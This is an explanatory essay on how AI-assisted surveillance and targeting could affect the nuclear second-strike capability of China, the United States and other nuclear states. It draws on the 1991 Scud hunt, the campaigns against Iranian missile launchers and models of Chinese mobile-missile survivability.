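# How AI affects second-strike capability in China, the United States and other nuclear states

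## What a second strike needs and where AI enters

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on it. Strategists treat this ability, more than the size of an arsenal, as the basis of nuclear deterrence, because a government that expects devastating retaliation has little to gain from attacking first. States protect the ability by hiding their weapons, armouring them, or preparing to fire them before an attack lands. These methods depend on what the two sides can see and how fast they can react. Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect both because it can sift satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than human analysts.

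Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the same advance in AI could threaten one arsenal and leave another almost untouched. According to estimates in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), nearly half of China's warheads are assigned to missiles on trucks, so better software for spotting missile trucks in satellite images would matter a good deal to China. It would hardly affect Britain, which keeps all its nuclear missiles on submarines. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, described a New York Times review of over 100 Chinese studies that voice this fear. As La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) pointed out, the review documents worries but does not prove that AI can already locate the missiles.

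### Basic terms

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), an essay for the American research institute RAND, complained that the United States was confusing deterrence with matching Soviet weapons. Wohlstetter wrote that one outmoded atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so an impressive force could still invite attack. Deterrence depends on the weapons that would be left to strike back. Analysts therefore speak of survivability, the likelihood that a weapon, or a given number of weapons, remains usable after an enemy first strike.

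A counterforce strike is an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Strategists call one that destroys the whole arsenal a "splendid first strike". A strike that destroys only part of the arsenal can still serve damage limitation, which means reducing the harm from an enemy's retaliation by destroying its weapons first or intercepting them.

Experts disagree about how much damage limitation is worth, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Most academic theorists hold that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the devastation would make relative numbers meaningless. American policy has long rested on the opposite view, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. American planners would therefore value an AI tool that finds more of the enemy's weapons,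 but not all of them, much more than these theorists would.

Nuclear weapons have three kinds of base:

- On land, missiles sit in silos or ride on mobile launchers. A silo is a hardened underground tube at a fixed and usually known place. A mobile launcher is a truck that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, and it survives by being somewhere the enemy does not expect.
- At sea, missile submarines carry long-range nuclear ballistic missiles and stay submerged for months. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so an enemy has to listen for them against a noisy background.
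- In the air, bombers and some fighter aircraft carry bombs or cruise missiles. They are easy targets on the runway and much harder ones once they have taken off.

Alert level is how ready these forces are to fire, including whether the warheads are on the missiles and whether the launchers have left their bases. Some states keep warheads on missiles that can fire at short notice, while others keep warheads and missiles in separate buildings. A state with ready forces and good sensors can launch on warning, firing its missiles after it detects an incoming attack but before the attack lands. China calls this "early warning counterstrike". Launching on warning saves weapons that are not hidden or armoured well enough to survive, but the state must decide within minutes on sensor data alone.

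### Surviving, ordering, getting through

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force: it must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate active defences, and destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation. Current arguments about AI mostly concern three of these, namely whether enough weapons would survive, whether the order would reach them, and whether the warheads would penetrate the attacker's defences.

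The same essay gives an example of how a country can own nuclear weapons and still have little chance of retaliating with them. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression foolish even for a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter replied that the bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the United States spread the bombers over ten places and put them in very strong shelters, he estimated that each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving so large an attack. Any that happened to be airborne would then have to get past an alert air defence.

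An attacker can try to break the sequence at each of the three points. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said an attacker could destroy the rival's entire arsenal, disable the networks that carry its orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fires. Destroying the arsenal is demanding because the attacker must suppress launch on warning and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers all at once, as AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains. The routes can also reinforce one another. Winter-Levy suggested that even a cyberattack that only delayed the defender's response could give the attacker time to find more launchers.

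### Four uses of AI

AI's most direct use is in finding and tracking weapons. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more data from satellites, aircraft and signals intercepts than its analysts can process. Machine learning could work through that backlog and combine faint traces from several sensors into one usable detection. Even an approximate position would be useful. In most unclassified models the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed.

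AI could also disrupt or speed up nuclear command and control, the sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order its nuclear forces to act. An attacker might use AI-assisted hacking to blind warning systems or block orders, while a defender might use AI to assess an alarm sooner. Secrecy makes it hard to judge how states use AI in these systems today. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) conclude that AI now contributes to many of them. They assume that it is used mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and still not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis.

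A third use is interception. Better software could predict a missile's path and help tell real warheads from decoys, although decoys are often much cheaper to build than interceptors.

The defender can also use AI to stay hidden. Lalwani cited the RAND scholar Edward Geist, who has argued that AI could improve military deception enough to offset an attacker's gains in surveillance. Defenders also have cheap methods that need no AI, such as dummy launchers and netting over roads. An attacker attempting a splendid first strike has to find every weapon, while the defender only has to keep a few hidden.

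### The arithmetic of survival

A simple formula connects better detection to the number of weapons left:

Expected survivors = N × (1 − d × k)

N is the number of launchers, d is the chance that the attacker finds any given one, and k is the chance that a launcher, once found, is destroyed. A launcher counts as found only if the attacker knows its location closely enough to target it when the weapons arrive.

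If the attacker finds half the launchers (d = 0.5) and destroys 90% of those it finds (k = 0.9), a force of 100 keeps 55 on average and a force of ten keeps 5.5. If AI and better sensors raise d to 0.9, the larger force keeps 19 and the smaller one 1.9. Both lose the same proportion, but 19 launchers with three warheads each, the most that China's DF-41 truck-borne missile is thought to carry, could still deliver 57 warheads. Two launchers might not be enough to deter an attacker, particularly if its missile defences stop some of what they fire.

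A small force is also more exposed to bad luck than a large one, which the averages don't show. The chance that no launcher survives is (d × k)^N. For ten launchers, it rises from about 0.03 per cent to about 12 per cent as the detection rate d goes from 0.5 to 0.9, and at 0.9 the chance that at most one survives is about 41 per cent. For 100 launchers, the chance of losing all of them stays below one in a billion even at the higher detection rate, and the number of survivors would nearly always be between about 10 and 30.

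Even perfect detection would not destroy every launcher. With d at 1 and k at 0.9, ten launchers out of 100 still survive. The attacker can assign two warheads to each target, which raises k to 0.99 if the two fail independently but doubles the number of warheads needed. Silos are at known locations, so their d is close to 1 even without AI, and their missiles' survival depends on k or on launching before the attacking warheads arrive.

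N must also be the number of separate targets rather than warheads, so a submarine with 40 warheads counts as one. If a state has one submarine on patrol, the chance of losing its whole force at sea is d × k.

The formula has an important flaw. It assumes that the attacker finds each launcher independently of the others, but a breakthrough in sensing could expose a whole class of weapons at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises two such scenarios: a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals the positions of nuclear submarines, and AI that pinpoints all mobile launchers. Nobody has demonstrated either one.

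Suppose the attacker has an even chance of a breakthrough that reveals every launcher, and finds none without it. The average d is still 0.5, and with k at 0.9 the expected number of survivors from 100 launchers is still 55. But all 100 survive half the time, and about ten survive otherwise. The chance that fewer than 20 survive rises from almost zero to about one in two. For ten launchers, the chance of losing every one rises from 0.03 per cent to about 17 per cent. If the attacker can use two warheads against each launcher, even the force of 100 has an 18 per cent chance of being destroyed completely. Having many launchers protects a state much less against a single discovery that defeats them all in the same way than against bad luck. Dependence between launchers can also help the defender, because one trick that fools the attacker's software may hide every launcher of that type.

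Neither side knows the true value of d. An attacker cannot rehearse against every enemy submarine and launcher, and a leader would have to risk cities on an estimate. Deterrence that rests on this doubt, without proof that many weapons would survive, is called first-strike uncertainty. Wohlstetter distrusted it, warning that a defender's uncertainty is not the same as the attacker's, since the attacker picks the moment and can study the defender's weaknesses beforehand. AI adds some weight to his warning. Winter-Levy observed in the 80,000 Hours interview that rivals can see a state building a vast network of undersea sensors and respond, but may not notice that it has got much better at reading data it already collects. A defender could then go on trusting an old estimate of d after the true figure had risen.

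### The nine arsenals

Actual forces are very unlike the identical launchers in the formula. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed, meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on high alert. Nearly all the high-alert warheads were American or Russian.

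The table uses their figures. The shares for the United States and Russia cover only long-range (strategic) warheads. Russia has a further 1,794 shorter-range warheads, all thought to be in central storage. The shares for China, India and Pakistan leave out a few dozen warheads that the estimates do not assign to any force in service. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| State | Stockpile (total with retired) | Land % | Sea % | Air % | Usual alert level |
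|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 (5,042) | 23 | 54 | 23 | High: 1,770 deployed, many on high alert |
| Russia | 4,400 (5,420) | 42 | 36 | 22 | High: 1,796 deployed, many on high alert |
| China | 620 | 85 | 12 | 3 | Low: nearly all in storage, perhaps 34 deployed |
| France | 290 (370) | 0 | 83 | 17 | 280 deployed, some on high alert |
| Britain | 225 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 120 deployed; one submarine always at sea with about 40 |
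| India | 190 | 63 | 7 | 29 | Low: mostly in storage, perhaps 12 at times on one submarine |
| Pakistan | 170 | 78 | 0 | 22 | Low: all in storage |
| Israel | 90 | 56 | 11 | 33 | Low: probably all in storage |
| North Korea | 60 | 100 (assumed) | 0 | 0 | None counted as deployed |

Some of these numbers are much more precise than others. The American figure rests on official disclosures, the most recent for September 2023, whereas Israel reveals nothing, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, which ended a source of official data on both countries.

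China's alert level is especially open to dispute. The estimate of 34 deployed warheads relies on private remarks by American officials that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, found no confirmation of those remarks. Because Xi Jinping has purged senior officers, they think he is unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

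### What makes the effects uneven

The number of targets an attacker must destroy matters most when it is small, as the arithmetic showed, and it is often lower than the stockpile suggests. Britain has 225 warheads but guarantees only one submarine at sea. China has fewer than a fifth as many warheads as the United States, but spreads its land-based missiles over about 775 launchers, including 320 silos.

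A state with several types of nuclear weapon is less likely to lose its whole force to one advance in detection. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of learning to find each of three unrelated types, its chance of learning to find all three would be one in a thousand. The United States and Russia have large forces on land, at sea and in the air, and an attacker would need a different kind of search for each. Britain has only submarine-launched weapons, though submarines are the hardest type to find. A state that depends on one command network loses some of the benefit of variety, because a failure of that network could stop launch orders from reaching any of its weapons.

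Readiness limits how many weapons a state can count on for a second strike. A mobile launcher in its garage is nearly as easy to find as a silo and far easier to destroy. A warhead in a depot cannot be used until it is brought to a missile, and the depot is itself a target. States can raise survivability by sending launchers out and loading warheads earlier in a crisis, but moving armed weapons makes accidents more likely, which brings in Wohlstetter's peacetime hurdle. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could create another danger, because states that fear for their weapons may move towards hair-trigger alert and feel bound to take ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

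Geography makes some countries' submarines easier to track than others. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. American submarines had direct access to two oceans. Even then, Winter-Levy said, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the entire Soviet arsenal.

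The value of d depends on the adversary's sensors, so an arsenal's survivability differs from one adversary to another. American satellites and Indian satellites have different chances of finding the same Chinese truck. Pakistan's forces might be safe enough against India but much less safe against the United States. All nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI, according to SIPRI (2025), but AI can only interpret what a state's satellites, aircraft and microphones have picked up.

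Finally, a state's own sensors and AI affect how well it can protect its forces. If it learns in time what the enemy can see, it can change how it hides them. Winter-Levy expects dangerous windows of vulnerability wherever an attacker's AI improves faster than the defender adapts. A state with good early warning can also launch on warning, so it need not rely on its silos surviving. However, it then relies on its sensors being right, and a false alarm becomes as dangerous as a missed attack.

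## Hunting mobile launchers in Iraq and Iran

No state has tried to destroy another's nuclear arsenal, although Ukraine's drones have hit some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. The closest test of whether an attacker can find mobile launchers comes from wars against states that used them to fire conventional missiles. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States hunted Iraq's launchers for six weeks and could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any. Israel hunted Iran's launchers in June 2025 and again, with the United States, from 28 February 2026, this time using AI to help pick targets. They did much better than the 1991 coalition, but Iran kept firing and later dug many launchers out of the rubble.

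### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq fired modified Scuds, a Soviet missile design from the 1960s, at Israel and Saudi Arabia, mostly from trucks. Over 43 days, coalition aircraft made roughly 1,500 strikes on targets connected with Iraq's ballistic missiles, according to findings from the US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey reprinted on Frontline's *weapons* page on the Scud. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives a higher figure of 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, perhaps because many patrols found nothing to bomb.

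Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen's *Gulf War Air Power Survey Summary Report* concluded that most, and perhaps all, of these targets were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that resembled launchers on infrared and radar sensors. UN inspectors who worked in Iraq after the war also found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

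Pilots had very little time to find a launcher after it fired. Iraq launched more than 80 per cent of its Scuds at night, and a launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes, which left an aircraft about 78 square miles to search. Crews on patrol saw 42 launches, but they found the launcher well enough to release a weapon in only eight of those cases (19 per cent).

The coalition had also gone to war without knowing where the mobile launchers would hide or which surveyed sites they would fire from. It knew of 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq and knocked them out in the opening days. Iraq never tried to use those positions, according to *Square Peg in a Round Hole* by the newsletter writer secretaryrofdefenserock.

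The hunt may still have had some effect. Iraqi launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days to about one a day afterwards, and the Pentagon attributed the drop to pressure from aircraft. But Riley (1995), in a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, reported that post-war analysis could not identify a single Scud that the coalition had destroyed before launch. Hitting a truck after it had fired was still worthwhile because Iraq could reload it, but hitting a nuclear launcher after it had fired would be too late to stop the missile.

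### Why the Scud hunt may be a poor guide

Analysts often cite 1991 as evidence that mobile nuclear missiles are safe. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, rejected the comparison for five reasons:

- The United States had hardly studied how Iraq based and moved its Scuds, whereas it could watch a nuclear rival's launchers for years.
- Iraqi crews took their orders by landline or courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. A nuclear state would be reluctant to do the same because it would lose quick contact with its missiles.
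- The coalition attacked with aircraft and conventional bombs. A nuclear-armed ballistic missile arrives faster and can destroy a launcher whose position is only roughly known.
- A Scud weighs less than half as much as a truck-borne intercontinental missile such as the Soviet SS-25, so it is easier to move and hide.
- Scuds carried conventional warheads and could not reach the United States, so aircrews took few risks to hit them.

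Long and Green also described the US effort to track Soviet mobile missiles, where the stakes were higher. A 1985 presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile force. An SS-25 travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and their radio messages could reveal routes and meeting points. The launcher and missile were also so heavy that they could use only certain roads. By comparing intercepts with satellite images over several years, analysts could learn where the convoys usually went.

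Nobody outside the government knows how well this worked. Censors removed the two pages of the NSA history that deal with mobile missiles. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but expected critics to object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have" to describe American capabilities. The reviewed article shows that the United States tried hard to find Soviet launchers, but its evidence that the United States could have found most of them in a war is much weaker.

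The campaigns against Iran tested part of Long and Green's argument. Israel had prepared for years and regarded the missiles as a serious danger, so two of the explanations for the failure in 1991 no longer applied. Neither campaign tested the advantage of attacking with nuclear weapons.

### Israel's campaign of June 2025

Israel's agents had infiltrated Iran's military and smuggled attack drones into the country long before the first strike. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Israel combined them with precision weapons to hit launchers and missile stores. Israeli aircraft soon faced little opposition over Iran, so they could wait there for launchers to appear.

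Israel claims it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran fired about 150 missiles in its first two waves and only tens in later waves. The smaller salvos are consistent with Israel's claim but do not prove it, because commanders also fire less when they keep launchers in tunnels or save missiles for later. In 1991, Iraq's launch rate fell by about four-fifths even though air strikes had no confirmed launcher kills.

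Even if the claim is accurate, two-thirds of Iran's launchers survived twelve days of attack by Israel, which had studied them for years and controlled the air. Israel may have used AI to sort its intelligence, but CSIS credits the result to infiltration, smuggled drones and precision weapons.

Iran had fully rebuilt its missile stock by February 2026, according to Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official cited in Panorama's *Iran, arsenale di missili ancora ingente*. If the 120 launchers Iran lost were a third of its force, about 240 remained in June 2025. But Israel put the force at about 470 when it reported on the next war, according to QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran’s missile launchers*. Either Iran added some 230 launchers in eight months, or at least one of the Israeli estimates was badly wrong.

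### Maven in the 2026 war

The American part of the 2026 campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, targeting software that the data company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. The software is partly meant to clear the backlog of unexamined imagery. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

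Maven's computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and draw a box around each possible target. The software puts these detections on one map with radar data, intercepted signals and documents. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. A human analyst checks the label, and the software then ranks the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator can order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. A large language model (Anthropic's Claude when the war began) answers analysts' questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

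The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya gives a hypothetical example of how Maven might expose a launcher. Someone mentions on Telegram that a missile truck has passed their house, and Maven matches the message with satellite data on military radio signals nearby. Combining sources this way would address a weakness of the Scud hunt, when anyone relying on a single sensor could mistake a tanker for a launcher.

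There is good evidence that Maven saves time. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces struck over 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

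Most of those targets were not launchers. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air-defence targets. *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (World Israel News, 2026) reports that the White House also counted more than 450 ballistic missile targets, between 3 and 4 per cent of the total. Striking a thousand targets in a day is a great feat of planning, but many of them were buildings whose positions analysts could have recorded months earlier.

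AI's contribution is difficult to separate from other factors. Maven shortened the time between sighting and strike, and delay was the problem that had defeated pilots in 1991. However, surveillance drones could send it live video only because Iran's air defences were too weak to keep them away. Comparing the campaign with that of 2025 does not isolate AI's effect either. Israel claimed to have destroyed or disabled a third of the launchers in twelve days in 2025 and about 60 per cent by some point in March 2026, but the later campaign lasted longer and included American forces. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed.

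The software also needs current data. On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly children. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, although it had become a school long before. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. If analysts could miss such an old change to a fixed building, they would have far more trouble tracking a truck whose position is out of date within minutes.

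### How many Iranian launchers survived

In early April, after about five weeks of bombing, CNN reported an American intelligence assessment that roughly half of Iran's launchers were intact. Israeli officers estimated that 20 to 25 per cent still worked. The estimates differ partly because Israel did not count launchers that were buried or stuck in caves and tunnels, according to CNN. Iran had 470 launchers before the war, so the American estimate implies that about 235 were left and the Israeli one about 95 to 120.

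American officials struggled to determine how many launchers were buried in the bunkers they had bombed, and Iranian crews were already digging some out and returning them to use, according to Ynet (2026). By 7 May, an American assessment put Iran's remaining mobile launchers at about 75 per cent of the pre-war number, according to Israel National News' *Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (2026). That would be about 350 launchers. New production might explain part of the rise, but many of the launchers that seemed lost in April had probably only been inaccessible.

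Experts who studied satellite images for CNN found that Iranian crews had used bulldozers and dump trucks to reopen 50 of 69 tunnel entrances at 18 underground missile complexes, according to The Media Line's *US Intelligence*. They estimated that about 1,000 missiles remained deep inside.

Estimates of Iran's missile stock are uncertain too. In November 2026 American agencies put it at between 1,500 and 2,500, with low confidence, because they could not tell how many missiles were ready to fire, in storage or recoverable from underground. Israeli officers put it at more than 1,500. Neither estimate supports the White House's declaration in April that the arsenal was "razed". La Nouvelle Tribune's *Iran : jusqu'à 2 500 missiles encore en stock* (2026) reported that launchers hidden underground could still return to service.

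After months of bombing and close surveillance, the United States still could not count Iran's missiles to within a thousand. An attacker planning a "splendid" first strike, one that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, would need a nearly exact count of the enemy's launchers beforehand.

### Can software learn to recognise a launcher?

Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued in 2019 that AI would not threaten nuclear deterrence because it lacked enough training images of nuclear missile launchers. Image-recognition software learns from labelled examples, and very few images show these launchers compared with the commercial trucks it must tell them apart from. Loss and Johnson added that software could not overcome this shortage by reasoning.

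War on the Rocks' *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* accepted the difficulty but replied that AI would not work alone. Spies, drones and satellites can collect images that never become public. Analysts can check what the software flags and narrow the search using what they know of an enemy's habits and bases. Such a system might need to work well only once, at a moment when the attacker happened to know where the weapons were.

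*Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes a system that recognised mobile targets with at least 95 per cent accuracy. The work focused particularly on excavators and road graders, which are hard to tell apart from above. But finding a few launchers among all the trucks in a country is much harder than labelling a vehicle in a picture.

Suppose a region holds 100 launchers and 100,000 trucks of similar size, and software identifies each type correctly 95 per cent of the time. It flags 95 launchers and 5,000 trucks, so only about one alarm in 54 is real. If a second sensor is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, the vehicles that both flag include about 90 launchers and 250 trucks, and more than a quarter of the alarms are real. Combining sensors, as Maven does, greatly reduces false alarms. But a good decoy looks like a launcher to both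 sensors, so their mistakes are related. Each check also misses some real launchers, and the two together miss about ten of the 100.

The shortage of images is a weaker objection to using AI to recognise launchers than it was in 2019. Recognition software is in daily military use, and two campaigns have given Israel and the United States a lot of footage of Iranian launchers in the open and under attack. That footage would be less useful against Chinese or Russian vehicles, which look different and move through different terrain. False alarms and launchers hidden from view, such as those inside mountains, are the larger obstacles today.

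### From Iran to a nuclear arsenal

Iran was an easier opponent than China or Russia would be in several ways. Its air defences were weak, and its territory is about a sixth the size of China's and a tenth the size of Russia's. CSIS doubts that the United States could count on air superiority in a war with China, which aircraft would need to linger over roads waiting for a launcher. Iranian crews also revealed their positions by firing repeatedly, whereas a nuclear state could hold its fire until it decided to retaliate.

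In other respects, Iran's experience understates the danger. Conventional bombs closed tunnel entrances that bulldozers could reopen, but nuclear warheads could do far more damage and leave fallout that would keep repair crews away. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers did not need to catch every launcher at the start and could return to the same sites for weeks.

That freedom would disappear against a nuclear state, because retaliation could begin during the hunt. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles after 28 February 2026, even as its enemies destroyed or buried a large part of its force. By Israel's lowest count, Iran still had about 95 working launchers in April. If each had carried one nuclear missile, and nine in ten had failed or been intercepted, nine or ten warheads would have got through. Riley notes that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force's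 best estimate was that an airstrike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead.

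## China's road-mobile missiles

China has about 136 trucks that can fire nuclear missiles at the continental United States. In a crisis they would scatter to tunnels and hiding places across the country, but on an ordinary day most are probably at about a dozen bases that outside researchers have mapped. The number that would survive an American first strike depends mainly on whether they had left those bases in time, and then on whether the United States could track them.

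### The force

Three types of mobile launcher make up most of this force. The DF-31A and the newer DF-31AG are thought to carry the same missile, which has a range of 11,200 km, but the DF-31AG's eight-axle truck performs better off-road. The third type carries the DF-41, a larger missile. Kristensen and colleagues estimate DF-41 numbers partly by counting garages in satellite images.

| Missile | Launchers | Brigades | Warheads per missile |
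|---|---|---|---|
| DF-31A | about 24 | 2 | 1 |
| DF-31AG | about 84, if each brigade has 12 | 7 | 1 (assumed) |
| DF-41 | about 28 | 2, perhaps 3 | up to 3 |
| DF-61 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The first three rows add up to 136 launchers with at most 192 warheads. That fits the same researchers' total of 475 intercontinental missile launchers, which leaves 137 after subtracting 320 new silos and 18 older ones.

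China first showed the DF-61 at a parade in September 2025, on a truck that looked identical to the DF-41's. The four on display apparently came from a brigade at Chifeng in northern China. A March 2026 satellite image of the brigade's base shows a vehicle that could be a launcher for either missile.

China also has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of about 4,000 km that can reach Guam but not the continental United States. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has perhaps 100 nuclear warheads and think most of the launchers have conventional missions. An attacker would struggle to tell from a picture which trucks carried nuclear weapons. If it wanted to protect its Asian bases as well as its cities, it might have to hunt for all 300 launchers.

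Wu Riqiang, a former missile engineer who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, used Chinese press reports to piece together how the mobile units operate. According to Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, the missiles spend peacetime in garrisons or underground facilities. When China's leaders see an attack coming, the launchers move to concealed sites, and they leave for their launch sites only after an order to fire. They can also stay underground during the attack and come out afterwards.

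A road-mobile launcher travels with a convoy, which is easier to spot than a single truck. The older DF-21's convoy included six service vehicles. The missiles could also fire only from sites that crews had surveyed beforehand, so an attacker that found and destroyed every site could stop the launches without hitting a launcher.

DF-31 launchers, unlike those of the Soviet SS-25, can probably use ordinary roads. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, estimated from photographs that a loaded DF-31 launcher is 2.5 metres wide and 18 metres long and weighs about 56 tonnes. These figures are near the limits for ordinary Chinese roads. Li, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, inferred that China may have accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range so that the missile could travel on these roads.

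### Why China accepted an uncertain second strike

Wu defines first-strike uncertainty as the probability that an attacker will suffer nuclear retaliation. The highest level is assured retaliation, in which some weapons would survive and be launched in retaliation even after a surprise attack on forces at their normal alert level. He lists four ways to achieve it: build a very large arsenal, keep a very quiet submarine at sea, keep silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or keep mobile missiles moving at random. China did none of these when he wrote.

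Scholars disagreed about whether China could deter anyone in that condition. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States could disarm China. Avery Goldstein argued that even a weak force deters, because an attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it. Wu rejected both positions because he thought Lieber and Press assumed perfect American intelligence and Goldstein overlooked that an attacker's uncertainty might be too small to deter it.

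Wu looked for the threshold in what foreign governments had believed about China. He concluded that they believed it could retaliate once it had missiles that could reach them and could move and hide those missiles to some extent. China's own leaders set a higher standard because they knew how many years their crews had needed before they could launch independently. Wu thinks this gap is stabilising because each government knows its own weaknesses and tends to overestimate the other's strength, so both hold back.

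Chinese leaders had modest aims for the arsenal. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the early weapons programme, wanted only a "rudimentary means of counter strike", and Deng Xiaoping called the weapons symbolic in 1983. In *Merits of Uncertainty*, a talk at an American weapons laboratory, Wu (2019) said the arsenal's survivability was low because leaders relied on the nuclear taboo, the strong international norm against using nuclear weapons, and put political control ahead of survivability. Constant patrols with armed missiles would have protected the force better, but they would also have put usable nuclear weapons in the hands of officers far from Beijing.

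In a related explanation, Li describes China's strategy as countering nuclear coercion, which means showing that nuclear threats against it are hollow. To do this, China must be able to demonstrate that it can hide some missiles, but it doesn't need to keep them on constant alert.

A deterrent that depends on concealment loses value as the enemy learns more. In 2013, Wu wrote that China's silos were invisible on Google Earth. Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* that researchers using open sources discovered 320 new silos in 2021. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) had warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that threats to China's ability to retaliate might push it to enlarge its force or adopt launch on warning.

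### Wu's model

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how much of China's force would have survived a first strike. For mobile missiles, the calculation has five steps:

1. Count the launchers and the warheads they carry.
2. Choose an alert level. In peacetime the launchers are in their garrisons, and on high alert they have moved to underground sites.
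3. Estimate the chance that the attacker detects a launcher at each point where it is exposed.
4. Estimate the chance that the attacker destroys a launcher it has detected.
5. Subtract the missiles and warheads that would fail to work.

Wu ran the model for a Soviet attack in 1984 and for American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He concluded that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured". China first showed a solid-fuel, road-mobile intercontinental missile in 2006, and the original version could not reach the continental United States from its bases. In 2000, therefore, Chinese retaliation against American cities would have depended on a few missiles in silos.

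Wu inferred from these results that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. The model supports the claim that few weapons would have survived, but it can't show why nobody attacked. The Soviet Union and the United States might have held back because they doubted they could destroy all of China's weapons, or because they had no reason to start a nuclear war. The results also depend on the model's detection probabilities, which outsiders can't check against American or Soviet intelligence records.

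Wu said in 2019 that American sensors and weapons were very unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, because China had the economic and technical capacity to compete. In *Merits of Uncertainty*, from a seminar on the same research, he added that to maintain its deterrent China would probably have to keep improving its forces and, if necessary, enlarge them.

### The same model in 2025 and 2035

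After Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025, CSIS published an article that applied Wu's method to a larger Chinese force. It used his detection probabilities and his assumption that launchers would disperse to underground sites in a crisis. For 2035, it assumed that every brigade now deployed or in development would have all its launchers.

In peacetime, very few mobile missiles survived in either year, because the garrisons are fixed and easy to target. Many more survived on high alert, but a strike in the 2030s could still leave at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Those launchers would be 16 per cent of today's 136, and a smaller share of the expanded force.

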